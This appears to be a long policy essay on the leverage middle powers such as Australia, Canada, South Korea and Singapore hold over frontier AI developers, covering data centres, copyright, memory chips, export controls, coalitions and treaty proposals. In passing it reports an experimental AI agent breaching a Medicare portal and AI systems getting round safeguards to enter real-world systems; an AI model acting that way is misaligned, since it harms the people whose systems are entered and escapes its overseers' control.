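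Anna-Maria Arabia argues that a regulator will be effective only if Australia attracts the training computers, and her argument has some merit. Inspectors can visit a building in Sydney, and an Australian court can order its operator to preserve logs or stop a training run. The government also gains bargaining power once the building exists, because the developer can choose another country before construction but afterwards has billions of dollars in one place. The economist Raymond Vernon called this shift the obsolescing bargain in 1971, drawing mainly on the experience of mining and oil companies. The shift is weaker for AI because the chips are most of the cost and wear out quickly, so the developer soon has to decide again whether to invest.

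A country can influence developers without hosting most of their training. The EU got OpenAI and Anthropic to sign its code of practice, although both do most of their training elsewhere. Hosting some training may also give a country little control over the riskiest work, since a developer could train its ordinary models in Sydney and run its riskier experiments in Texas. Even having a developer based in the country achieves little without a law. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, yet the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists controls on training and internal use among the gaps in Britain's arrangements.

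### Competing for the investment

Ministers may be reluctant to demand much from companies they are trying to attract. PM&C wrote in its September consultation paper that "we cannot afford to forgo data centre investment". Any developer negotiating with the government can read that and will doubt that ministers would reject a large project over a safety condition.

Senator David Pocock, a member of the committee, wrote a 69-page dissent from its report. He accuses the major parties of relying on "unrealistic promises of 'leverage'", according to CPA's *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper. He wants a pause on all data centre approvals until strict rules are in place, and a 5% levy on data centre revenue. Daswin De Silva, an AI researcher at La Trobe University, expects the American labs to "dictate many of the terms locally". He made the prediction in Scimex's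 *EXPERT REACTION*, a collection of academics' comments on Albanese's July speech.

Corrs warns that excessive standards could deter investment. That is a reasonable concern about the power and water rules, which could add a lot to the cost of a site. Safety conditions like those in force in California would add much less. A $50 million condition would decide where a developer built a site with $30 billion of chips only if the competing locations were otherwise almost equal.

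The more serious risk probably comes after a site opens, when halting a training run would embarrass the minister who opened it and might deter the next investor. Australia would do better to write the right to inspect, test and stop into the original approval, so that nobody has to make the politically difficult decision to add it later.

### Copyright

Officials from the Attorney-General's Department told the September hearing that copyright is the "key concern" of frontier developers considering Australia. Under current law, developers cannot train there on Australian books, songs and journalism without permission. The government has ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would let developers copy such works for training without asking. De Silva says Anthropic's investment depends on such an exception.

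However, the law covers copying in Australia, so it doesn't stop a company from training abroad on an Australian song. The committee complained in October that developers are already doing this without paying, according to Xinhua. The music rights body APRA AMCOS says that no major AI platform has asked it for an Australian licence in four years. Singapore has had a copyright exception for computational data analysis since 2021. Developers therefore need Australia's permission to use most Australian material only if they want to train in Australia, and the government wants them to train there at least as much as they do.

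The government could still offer easier copyright terms in exchange for safety commitments. Documents tabled in September show that it was considering letting AI companies use Australian works if they signed financial deals with a substantial number of rights holders. That would fall short of Albanese's promise in July that no company would use Australian creative work without the creator's consent, because not every rights holder would have agreed to a deal.

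The committee wants companies to pay creators or face penalties, according to Dynamic Business. Pocock opposes any change to the law and says Australia "must not become the copyright equivalent of the Cayman Islands". Trading copyright protection for AI safety would be unfair to musicians and writers, because they would bear much of the cost of protecting everyone. The government could also make this concession only once, since a developer that has trained a model on a novel has little reason to bargain over it again.

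### Korean memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest thing any of the four countries supplies, and a new factory for it takes years to build. It consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the main processor, so that data reaches the processor very quickly. Without HBM, an AI chip would spend most of its time waiting for data. In 2025 two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, made roughly four-fifths of the world's supply, and the American company Micron made nearly all the rest.

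OpenAI needs memory chips from Samsung and SK Hynix. In October 2025 Sam Altman flew to Seoul, met President Lee Jae-myung and signed preliminary agreements for the two companies to supply OpenAI's data centre programme. The companies spoke of up to 900,000 wafers of memory a month, a large share of the world's output. Ten months later OpenAI still hadn't registered a representative under Korea's AI Basic Act. There is no public sign that the Korean government ever linked the supply agreements to registration.

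The South Korean government had good reasons not to ban chip exports. It doesn't own the chips, and the manufacturers mostly sell them to Nvidia and other chip designers, so a ban would hurt every developer, including Anthropic, which had registered. A ban would also do great damage at home, because semiconductors of all kinds made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025. A government would not risk that to make a developer submit a form, or even to enforce the safety duties in Article 32.

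The United States could also retaliate, because Korean factories depend on American equipment and software. Washington already used that dependence in December 2024, when it restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China and applied the rule to chips made in South Korea.

South Korea has been the target of a ban of this kind. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers kept their factories running, found other suppliers and invested in Korean ones, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. Customers who fear another cut-off usually start replacing the supplier, which makes the next threat less effective.

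### Minerals

AI hardware needs small amounts of many metals, including gallium, and China produces about 98% of the world's primary gallium. Australia mines more than a third of the world's lithium, but that goes mainly into batteries. The Perth USAsia Centre points out that Australia has enough mineral reserves to matter in the AI supply chain but lacks the processing and manufacturing to become a major chip producer.

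Australia has promised its minerals to the United States without asking for anything on AI safety. In October 2025 the two governments agreed on a US$8.5 billion list of mining and processing projects. One of them, in Western Australia, could eventually supply up to 10% of the world's gallium. If Australia withheld that gallium to put pressure on OpenAI, Australian miners and the American government would notice immediately, but OpenAI would notice only after the shortage had passed through refiners, chipmakers and data centre owners.

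### Contracts and researchers

A government can choose its own suppliers without passing a law, but the revenue it offers them is modest. If all of Australia's roughly 200,000 federal public servants had an AI subscription at US$30 a month, the supplier would earn US$72 million a year, or 0.14% of OpenAI's revenue. Defence work could be worth more, and having a government as a customer also reassures banks and hospitals about the supplier.

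Australia could buy only from developers that promise to report any incident involving a government system within three days, including one caused by an experimental model the government never bought. OpenAI would then have had to report the Medicare breach in August. The condition would apply equally to every supplier, so it should not conflict with trade agreements. Favouring local companies would be harder to reconcile with those agreements. Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reports that Australian technology firms want the government to favour local companies even if it has to bypass free trade agreements.

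Research talent is scarce. A democracy cannot stop researchers from taking jobs in San Francisco, but it can try to hire them. Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the industry department, told the September hearing that Australians in Silicon Valley had already agreed to come home to work at the AI Safety Institute, and that local training would bring back more.

### Who received Mythos Preview

Governments also need things from developers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, and decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic let selected organisations use the model through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model.

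The Australian government wasn't among the first to get the model. Anthropic had reportedly briefed Australian agencies but not given them access, and the Australian Signals Directorate would not tell Information Age whether it had asked for access. A spokesperson said in April that Australia was working with Anthropic to learn of emerging vulnerabilities, according to The Star's *Australia working with Anthropic over cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026).

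| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos Preview | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | The US and British governments, and about 50 mainly American organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | Defensive security work |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including the Australian government and some Australian companies | Each must first meet Anthropic's security requirements |

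Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose new partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia* reports that access in Australia was "tightly scoped" to organisations that defend critical infrastructure or build and run systems in core sectors.

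Anthropic would not name the countries. The *Financial Times* reported that they included Canada, South Korea, Japan, India and several European states. Capital Brief, citing the same report, adds NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom. All three Korean companies run systems that many people depend on, and SK Telecom is an investor in Anthropic, so the list does not show that Korean companies were included because they make memory chips.

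The newspaper's list, as IDM gives it, has fourteen countries and doesn't include Singapore. Anthropic spoke of more than fifteen, so Singapore may have been one of those the newspaper didn't name.

The eight-week wait probably did Australia limited harm. Australians use Windows and iPhones, so they benefited when Microsoft and Apple fixed flaws in their products. But no American company was going to search the code of an Australian government portal. Anthropic also expected other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so a government that one company turned away would not have to wait indefinitely.

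Anthropic had a legitimate reason to restrict the model and was not punishing anyone, but a company still decided which governments could use the best available tool for defending their networks, and in what order. A minister who depends on a developer might hesitate to fine it. There is no evidence yet that Australian ministers have hesitated, and they announced the six duties five months after getting access to the model.

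### The American veto

A developer can keep a promise of access only while its government permits it. On 12 June, ten days after the Glasswing expansion, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived by letter at 5.21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so an Australian researcher in San Francisco could not use a model she might have helped to build. Anthropic's other models, presumably including Mythos Preview, remained available.

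A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the directive an escalation in American export controls on AI. The directive lasted 18 days, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the American government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

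Bradshaw told the September hearing that her agency's access to frontier models is "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". She wants companies to host models in Australia for extra resilience. Chris Crozier, the Defence Department's chief AI officer, said the military cannot depend on offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off".

Local hosting would help if someone cut an undersea cable, but it would not have helped in June. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026), the letter that ended the restrictions removed the licence requirement for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". American rules can therefore apply to a model that is already abroad and changes hands there. Even if Anthropic had been running Fable 5 in Sydney, it would have had to cut off its Australian users.

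Australian data centres also need American permission to get the most advanced AI chips, because the United States controls their export. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let 18 close allies, including Australia, Canada and South Korea, buy these chips with few restrictions, while limiting how many Singapore could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. Australia would have benefited from the rule, but its plans to host training depend on American policy remaining favourable.

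### Inputs a government can afford to withhold

Site approvals, grid connections and government contracts give middle powers their most usable leverage. A government can refuse them to one developer and grant them to a rival that accepts its conditions. If a developer pulls out, the country loses an investment or has to buy another product, but what it already has keeps working.

Memory chips and minerals are poor leverage because a government can hardly withhold them from one developer alone. It would have to cut off chip designers or refiners that supply the whole industry, which would hurt its own exporters first and prompt the American government to intervene. Favourable copyright terms may attract a developer, but refusing them would deprive it of little because it already has most of what they would offer.

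Australia could probably get early access, incident reports and a right to inspect from a developer that trains models at a site in Sydney, because these are small concessions compared with the value of the site. But as with market access, it could not expect the developer to hold back a model worldwide, because the developer could finish the training elsewhere. Australia's demands would be more credible if it reserved some of the site's computing capacity and its agencies kept open-weight models ready to run there, because the developer could not switch those models off during a dispute.

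## Do middle powers gain leverage by acting together?

In January 2026 Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that countries should build coalitions issue by issue, with partners who share enough common ground to act. The former British foreign secretary William Hague (2026) quotes the speech and suggests "plurilateral" networks, in which willing states go ahead without the rest. In September Albanese planned to tell a summit in New York that middle powers "must accept their responsibility to play a stronger role", according to The Queenslander's *Australia joins global calls to rein in AI expansion* (2026).

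Middle powers have acted together on frontier AI mostly by signing declarations, none of which binds developers. But a joint demand could in principle succeed where one country's demand would fail.

### What a joint market could demand

Take the illustrative developer with revenue of US$50 billion a year and a gross margin of 40%, and suppose its revenue follows the shares of Claude use. South Korea then supplies 3.7%, Canada 1.7%, Australia 1.6% and Singapore 0.4%, or 7.4% together:

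$50 billion × 0.074 × 0.40 = $1.48 billion a year

If Australia alone demanded that the developer spend $1 billion a year on defences against foreign intelligence services, the developer would leave, because its Australian profit is only $320 million. If all four countries made the demand, the developer would do better to stay, unless the precedent cost it another $480 million or more. The defences would benefit everyone, because a developer can hardly protect one country's copy of a model better than the rest.

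That creates an incentive to free ride. Without Singapore, the other three are still worth $1.4 billion, so Singapore could stay out, avoid the quarrel and get the safer model anyway. Australia or Canada could reason the same way, but if both stayed out, the remaining profit would fall to $820 million and the developer would leave. South Korea is the one country the group can't do without, because the other three are worth only $740 million.

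The threat also has to be believable. Each government would be threatening to cut off its own hospitals and banks from the developer's service, so it would want to be sure the others would do the same. If Australia blocked a developer and Canada didn't, Australians would lose the service and the developer would lose a fifth of what the threat was meant to cost it.

Including the EU would solve the problem of size, since its market may be ten times Australia's. But the EU already has its own rules and would have little reason to renegotiate them with Australia.

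### Sharing tests and incident reports

Middle powers can pool the work of testing without making threats. Testing ten important releases a year would take about seven specialists and cost roughly A$2 million. If four institutes each did all of it, they would need 28 specialists and A$8 million. Sharing the work would save about A$6 million, which matters little to four rich countries, and 21 specialists, who are harder to find.

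Through the Access Consortium, the medicines regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK already divide up the evaluation of a new drug, read each other's work, and then decide separately whether to approve it. Safety institutes could divide up the testing of frontier models in a similar way, with one testing for cyber attack risks and another for biological weapons risks. However, a drug company cooperates because it can't sell the drug without approval. None of the four institutes can keep a model off the market, so a developer could decline a joint test as easily as a national one.

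Incident reports may be the best thing for middle powers to share. Governments could agree on one definition of an incident and one reporting form, and pass each report to the others. A flaw that an AI agent finds in an Australian portal may also exist on a Canadian server running the same software, and a warning from Australia would let Canada fix it. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger working together than apart.

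Some of this has begun, mostly in pairs and with Britain as one of the pair:

- On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that covers sharing information on frontier risks, coordinated evaluations and possible staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).
- On 12 November Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent aboard a British aircraft carrier in Oslo. A Norwegian government hub will seek closer cooperation with the UK's AI Security Institute on testing. The statement is not binding, but the two governments want to follow it with a memorandum, as Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports.

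Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help advance this kind of cooperation. Britain is the natural organiser because it has by far the strongest AI safety institute. But separate agreements with Britain don't give Australia and Canada a common position towards OpenAI.

### Washington and the difficulty of holding together

Acting together should reduce the risk of retaliation. In 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. If ten countries had defended the same tax, he would have had to break off talks with all ten, which would have cost American importers and exporters more.

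The United States negotiates with each country separately, which makes it harder for middle powers to act together. It can offer a tariff exemption to the first country that gives way, leaving the others with a smaller combined market and more to fear. A coalition could agree to penalise members who defect, but a government under American pressure would probably fear the United States more than the coalition's penalties.

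Dependence on the United States for security further limits middle powers' leverage. About 28,500 American troops are stationed in South Korea, Canada shares its air defences with the United States, and Australia is waiting for American submarines. Their governments would be reluctant to put these arrangements at risk over model testing. Even Britain is careful. When its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, spoke in April 2026 about working with other countries on AI security, she said this should not be seen as weakening the "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*.

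Brookings points out that the United States leads its own coalition, Pax Silica. This pact on AI supply chains has 24 signatories, including South Korea, and middle powers may end up in it by default if they don't organise something themselves. Members can still regulate AI developers, but the pact gives Washington a regular meeting at which to object.

The four countries also want different things. South Korea favours duties that spare its own developers, Singapore has much to lose by joining a group that Washington or Beijing considers hostile, and Canada wants to promote its own developer, Cohere. Australia has no comparable developer, which may be one reason its government has gone furthest in announcing duties. All four want more data centres, and if three attached a costly safety condition to new sites, the fourth could advertise that it had no such condition.

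### From Seoul to the Paris Call

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies made the most specific promises so far. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, stating the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risk below that level.

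The evaluation group METR later counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them among the twenty signatories. They included South Korea's Naver and Canada's Cohere, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A rate of 60% is respectable for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, and it covers the developers that matter most. But it only measures whether companies published a framework, and a published framework can have vague thresholds. Nobody at the summit was responsible for checking whether a company would stop work on a model that crossed one.

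California later gave the promise legal force in SB 53, which may have been easier to pass because the leading companies had already agreed to much of it in Seoul.

Governments did less well at keeping their own promise. At Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even its general statement. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, gave more attention to access to AI and its economic benefits.

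The break-ins of 2026 brought safety back. On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They cited AI systems that had recently got round safeguards and entered real-world systems, and wanted three things:

1. companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks;
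2. governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents;
3. UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and convene states when a model's abilities crossed a threshold.

When Albanese signed the call for shared incident reports, his office already knew about Australia's own incident, the Medicare breach, but the public did not.

Only governments can make testing mandatory, and Australia, Canada and Singapore had no law requiring it when they signed the call. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development, welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN that week but wanted practical solutions, its head said (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). About 30 countries had signed the call by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

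Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call followed on 9 November, and this time companies signed too. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to having ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This commitment would cover an experimental agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal. Governments and developers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

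The other provisions are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a developer can decide that it isn't appropriate. On incidents, the signatories only see value in better reporting and in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, so OpenAI could have signed this in August and still waited 29 days to email Services Australia.

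| | September call, at launch | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | No |
| South Korea | No | No |
| UK | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No |
| China | No | No |

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA says the text is too weak. It contains no shared limits on risk, which governments had agreed to work on two and a half years earlier. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a report in BetaKit, notes that nobody has explained how the commitments will be enforced.

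South Korea is on neither list, even though it hosted the Seoul summit and would supply half of the four countries' joint market. It may have wanted to protect its trade deal, but we can't tell that from its absence alone. Australia announced its six duties the day after the Paris meeting, and those duties would do more to change how developers behave than signing would have.

Chatham House (2026) argued in March, before the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins, that the political economy of AI made international coordination "close to impossible", and that states should prepare to use a crisis to get past the deadlock. The break-ins were a small test of that idea. They led to two declarations in under two months, which is fast for diplomacy, but no common rules. A worse incident might lead to more, particularly if governments had already agreed on a text.

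### Building a model together

Middle powers could also try to become less dependent by training a frontier model together. Pooling would reduce each country's costs, but not for long. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of keeping up grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year. If four countries split the cost equally, each would be paying as much as it would have paid alone at the start once the total quadrupled, which would take two years at the lower rate and about 13 months at the higher rate.

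Forethought, a research group, also advises middle powers against trying to catch up and suggests they build things advanced AI will need, such as factories, robots, solar panels and semiconductors. These would give middle powers something to trade even if they never trained a leading model.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes instead that the United States lead the shared project. Allied governments and private developers would form a partnership, get the most advanced chips first, and gradually move the largest and riskiest training runs into the partnership. Companies outside it could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's. Members would have less reason to cut corners on safety if they had a secure lead over everyone else.

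As a member, Australia could hope for inspectors on site and a guaranteed copy of the model. But by the paper's own account, the partnership would be more bureaucratic than the market and would concentrate frontier development further, from perhaps four projects to one. The junior partners would also depend even more on the American government, and a seat on a joint board might not protect them from another cut-off like the one in June.

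A smaller version seems more realistic. Several countries would together buy computers for their institutes and agencies and run open-weight models on them. Britain and Norway plan to explore joint work on computing infrastructure. A shared pool would give its members a fallback during a dispute, but not a frontier model.

### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

In September, soon after Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins", Albanese also called for the United States and China to agree on a pact like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that humans "remain in control" (Information Age, *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards*, 2026).

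Small states have started international negotiations before. Ireland began pressing for a limit on the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958, and the General Assembly adopted its resolution in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union then took most of the decade to negotiate a treaty. Ireland had put the subject on the agenda, but the two powers negotiated because each wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, a motive Ireland couldn't have supplied.

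The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have a much more ambitious plan for middle powers to force the issue. They are worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and they think any country that automates AI research first could gain a permanent advantage over all others. Their treaty would work in stages:

1. It takes effect once its members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people.
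2. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services.
3. If a country goes on with dangerous research outside an agreed system of inspection, all members impose penalties together, rising from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

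As more countries join, staying out becomes more expensive, until one superpower joins to avoid isolation and leaves the other alone.

The first stage is harder than it sounds. Australia, Canada, South Korea and Singapore have about 1.5% of the world's people and perhaps 6% of its economic output. The 20 countries behind the September call have roughly 6% of the people and 15% of the output, and they agreed only to a page of requests. The coalition would need India, or several other very populous countries that have shown little interest in stopping AI development.

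Sanctions are, in theory, the strongest part of the plan. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Together the Netherlands and South Korea could probably stop most production of new AI chips. But the chips already in American data centres would keep working for years. ASML and the Korean chipmakers also depend on American technology, and both countries rely on the United States for their defence. Sanctions would therefore hurt the members sooner than they hurt the target.

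Conjecture and ControlAI also concede that sanctions might not be enough once a superpower believed superintelligence was close. A government that expected to gain an overwhelming advantage within a year would accept reduced trade in the meantime. So the coalition has to form early, when the danger still looks speculative and voters would see only the downsides.

Members could count the chips in Sydney or Toronto, but they would need American or Chinese consent to do so in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Satellite images can show where a large data centre is and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would also have to look for smaller and smaller sites as training methods improved. If the computing needed to reach the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about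 10²⁵ within two years to have the same effect.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoids some of these problems by starting with the United States and China. It argues that if those two agreed, they could bring in or suppress other developers, using sanctions where necessary. Even then, the paper accepts that some advances in AI would make reliable monitoring impossible. Starting with the United States and China is more plausible, but it leaves middle powers with little role beyond persuasion.

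Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* calls the Conjecture and ControlAI paper "admirably honest" about what its goal would take. In Leicht's reading, that includes threatening to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. Leicht sees no way an American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. That seems right as long as the United States thinks it is winning the AI race. It is hard to picture Australia threatening an American data centre over a danger that the US government doesn't recognise.

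Middle powers may have a better chance of influencing the superpowers by changing what they believe about the AI race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the assumption that a pause goes against a state's interest. A government will race if it thinks the winner gets an obedient superintelligence, but a mutual halt can be better than winning if it thinks even the winner is likely to lose control. Evidence from a trusted third country's tests could shift that judgement a little, and collecting it costs far less than a trade war.

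### Copying California or Brussels instead

A country like Australia has a strong case for skipping the coalition and copying the EU's code of practice or California's SB 53. Developers already have to obey those rules, so Australia would probably meet little resistance from the companies or the US government, and it wouldn't have to negotiate a shared text with countries like South Korea and Singapore. Leicht and Ball argue that middle powers should focus on adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments, rather than on either approach, because they can compete successfully there.

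The sceptics are mostly right about safety frameworks and security controls. Four middle powers would take years to negotiate a standard, and it would probably resemble the EU's.

Copying also has risks. Australia has no vote on Californian or EU laws, and the copied rules may miss what matters locally, as SB 53 would probably have missed the Medicare breach. Most importantly, under a copied reporting duty, a developer tells Australia only about incidents it knows affect Australia. The government doesn't learn what the developer has reported to Canada, Norway or South Korea.

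*Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) describes a proposal by Canadian foreign-policy experts for Canada and the EU to draw up a Middle Power Charter, which would unite democracies in cooperating on essential technologies. Tapscott wants AI governance at its centre. If other countries could join, they would gain leverage from the size of the EU's market, though they would mostly be following the EU's rules.

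Middle powers could also copy the costly rules and negotiate only over incident reports. Australia, Canada and Norway all asked for shared reporting in September and could begin without waiting for South Korea. Once OpenAI has written a report for one government, sending it to two more takes almost no extra work.
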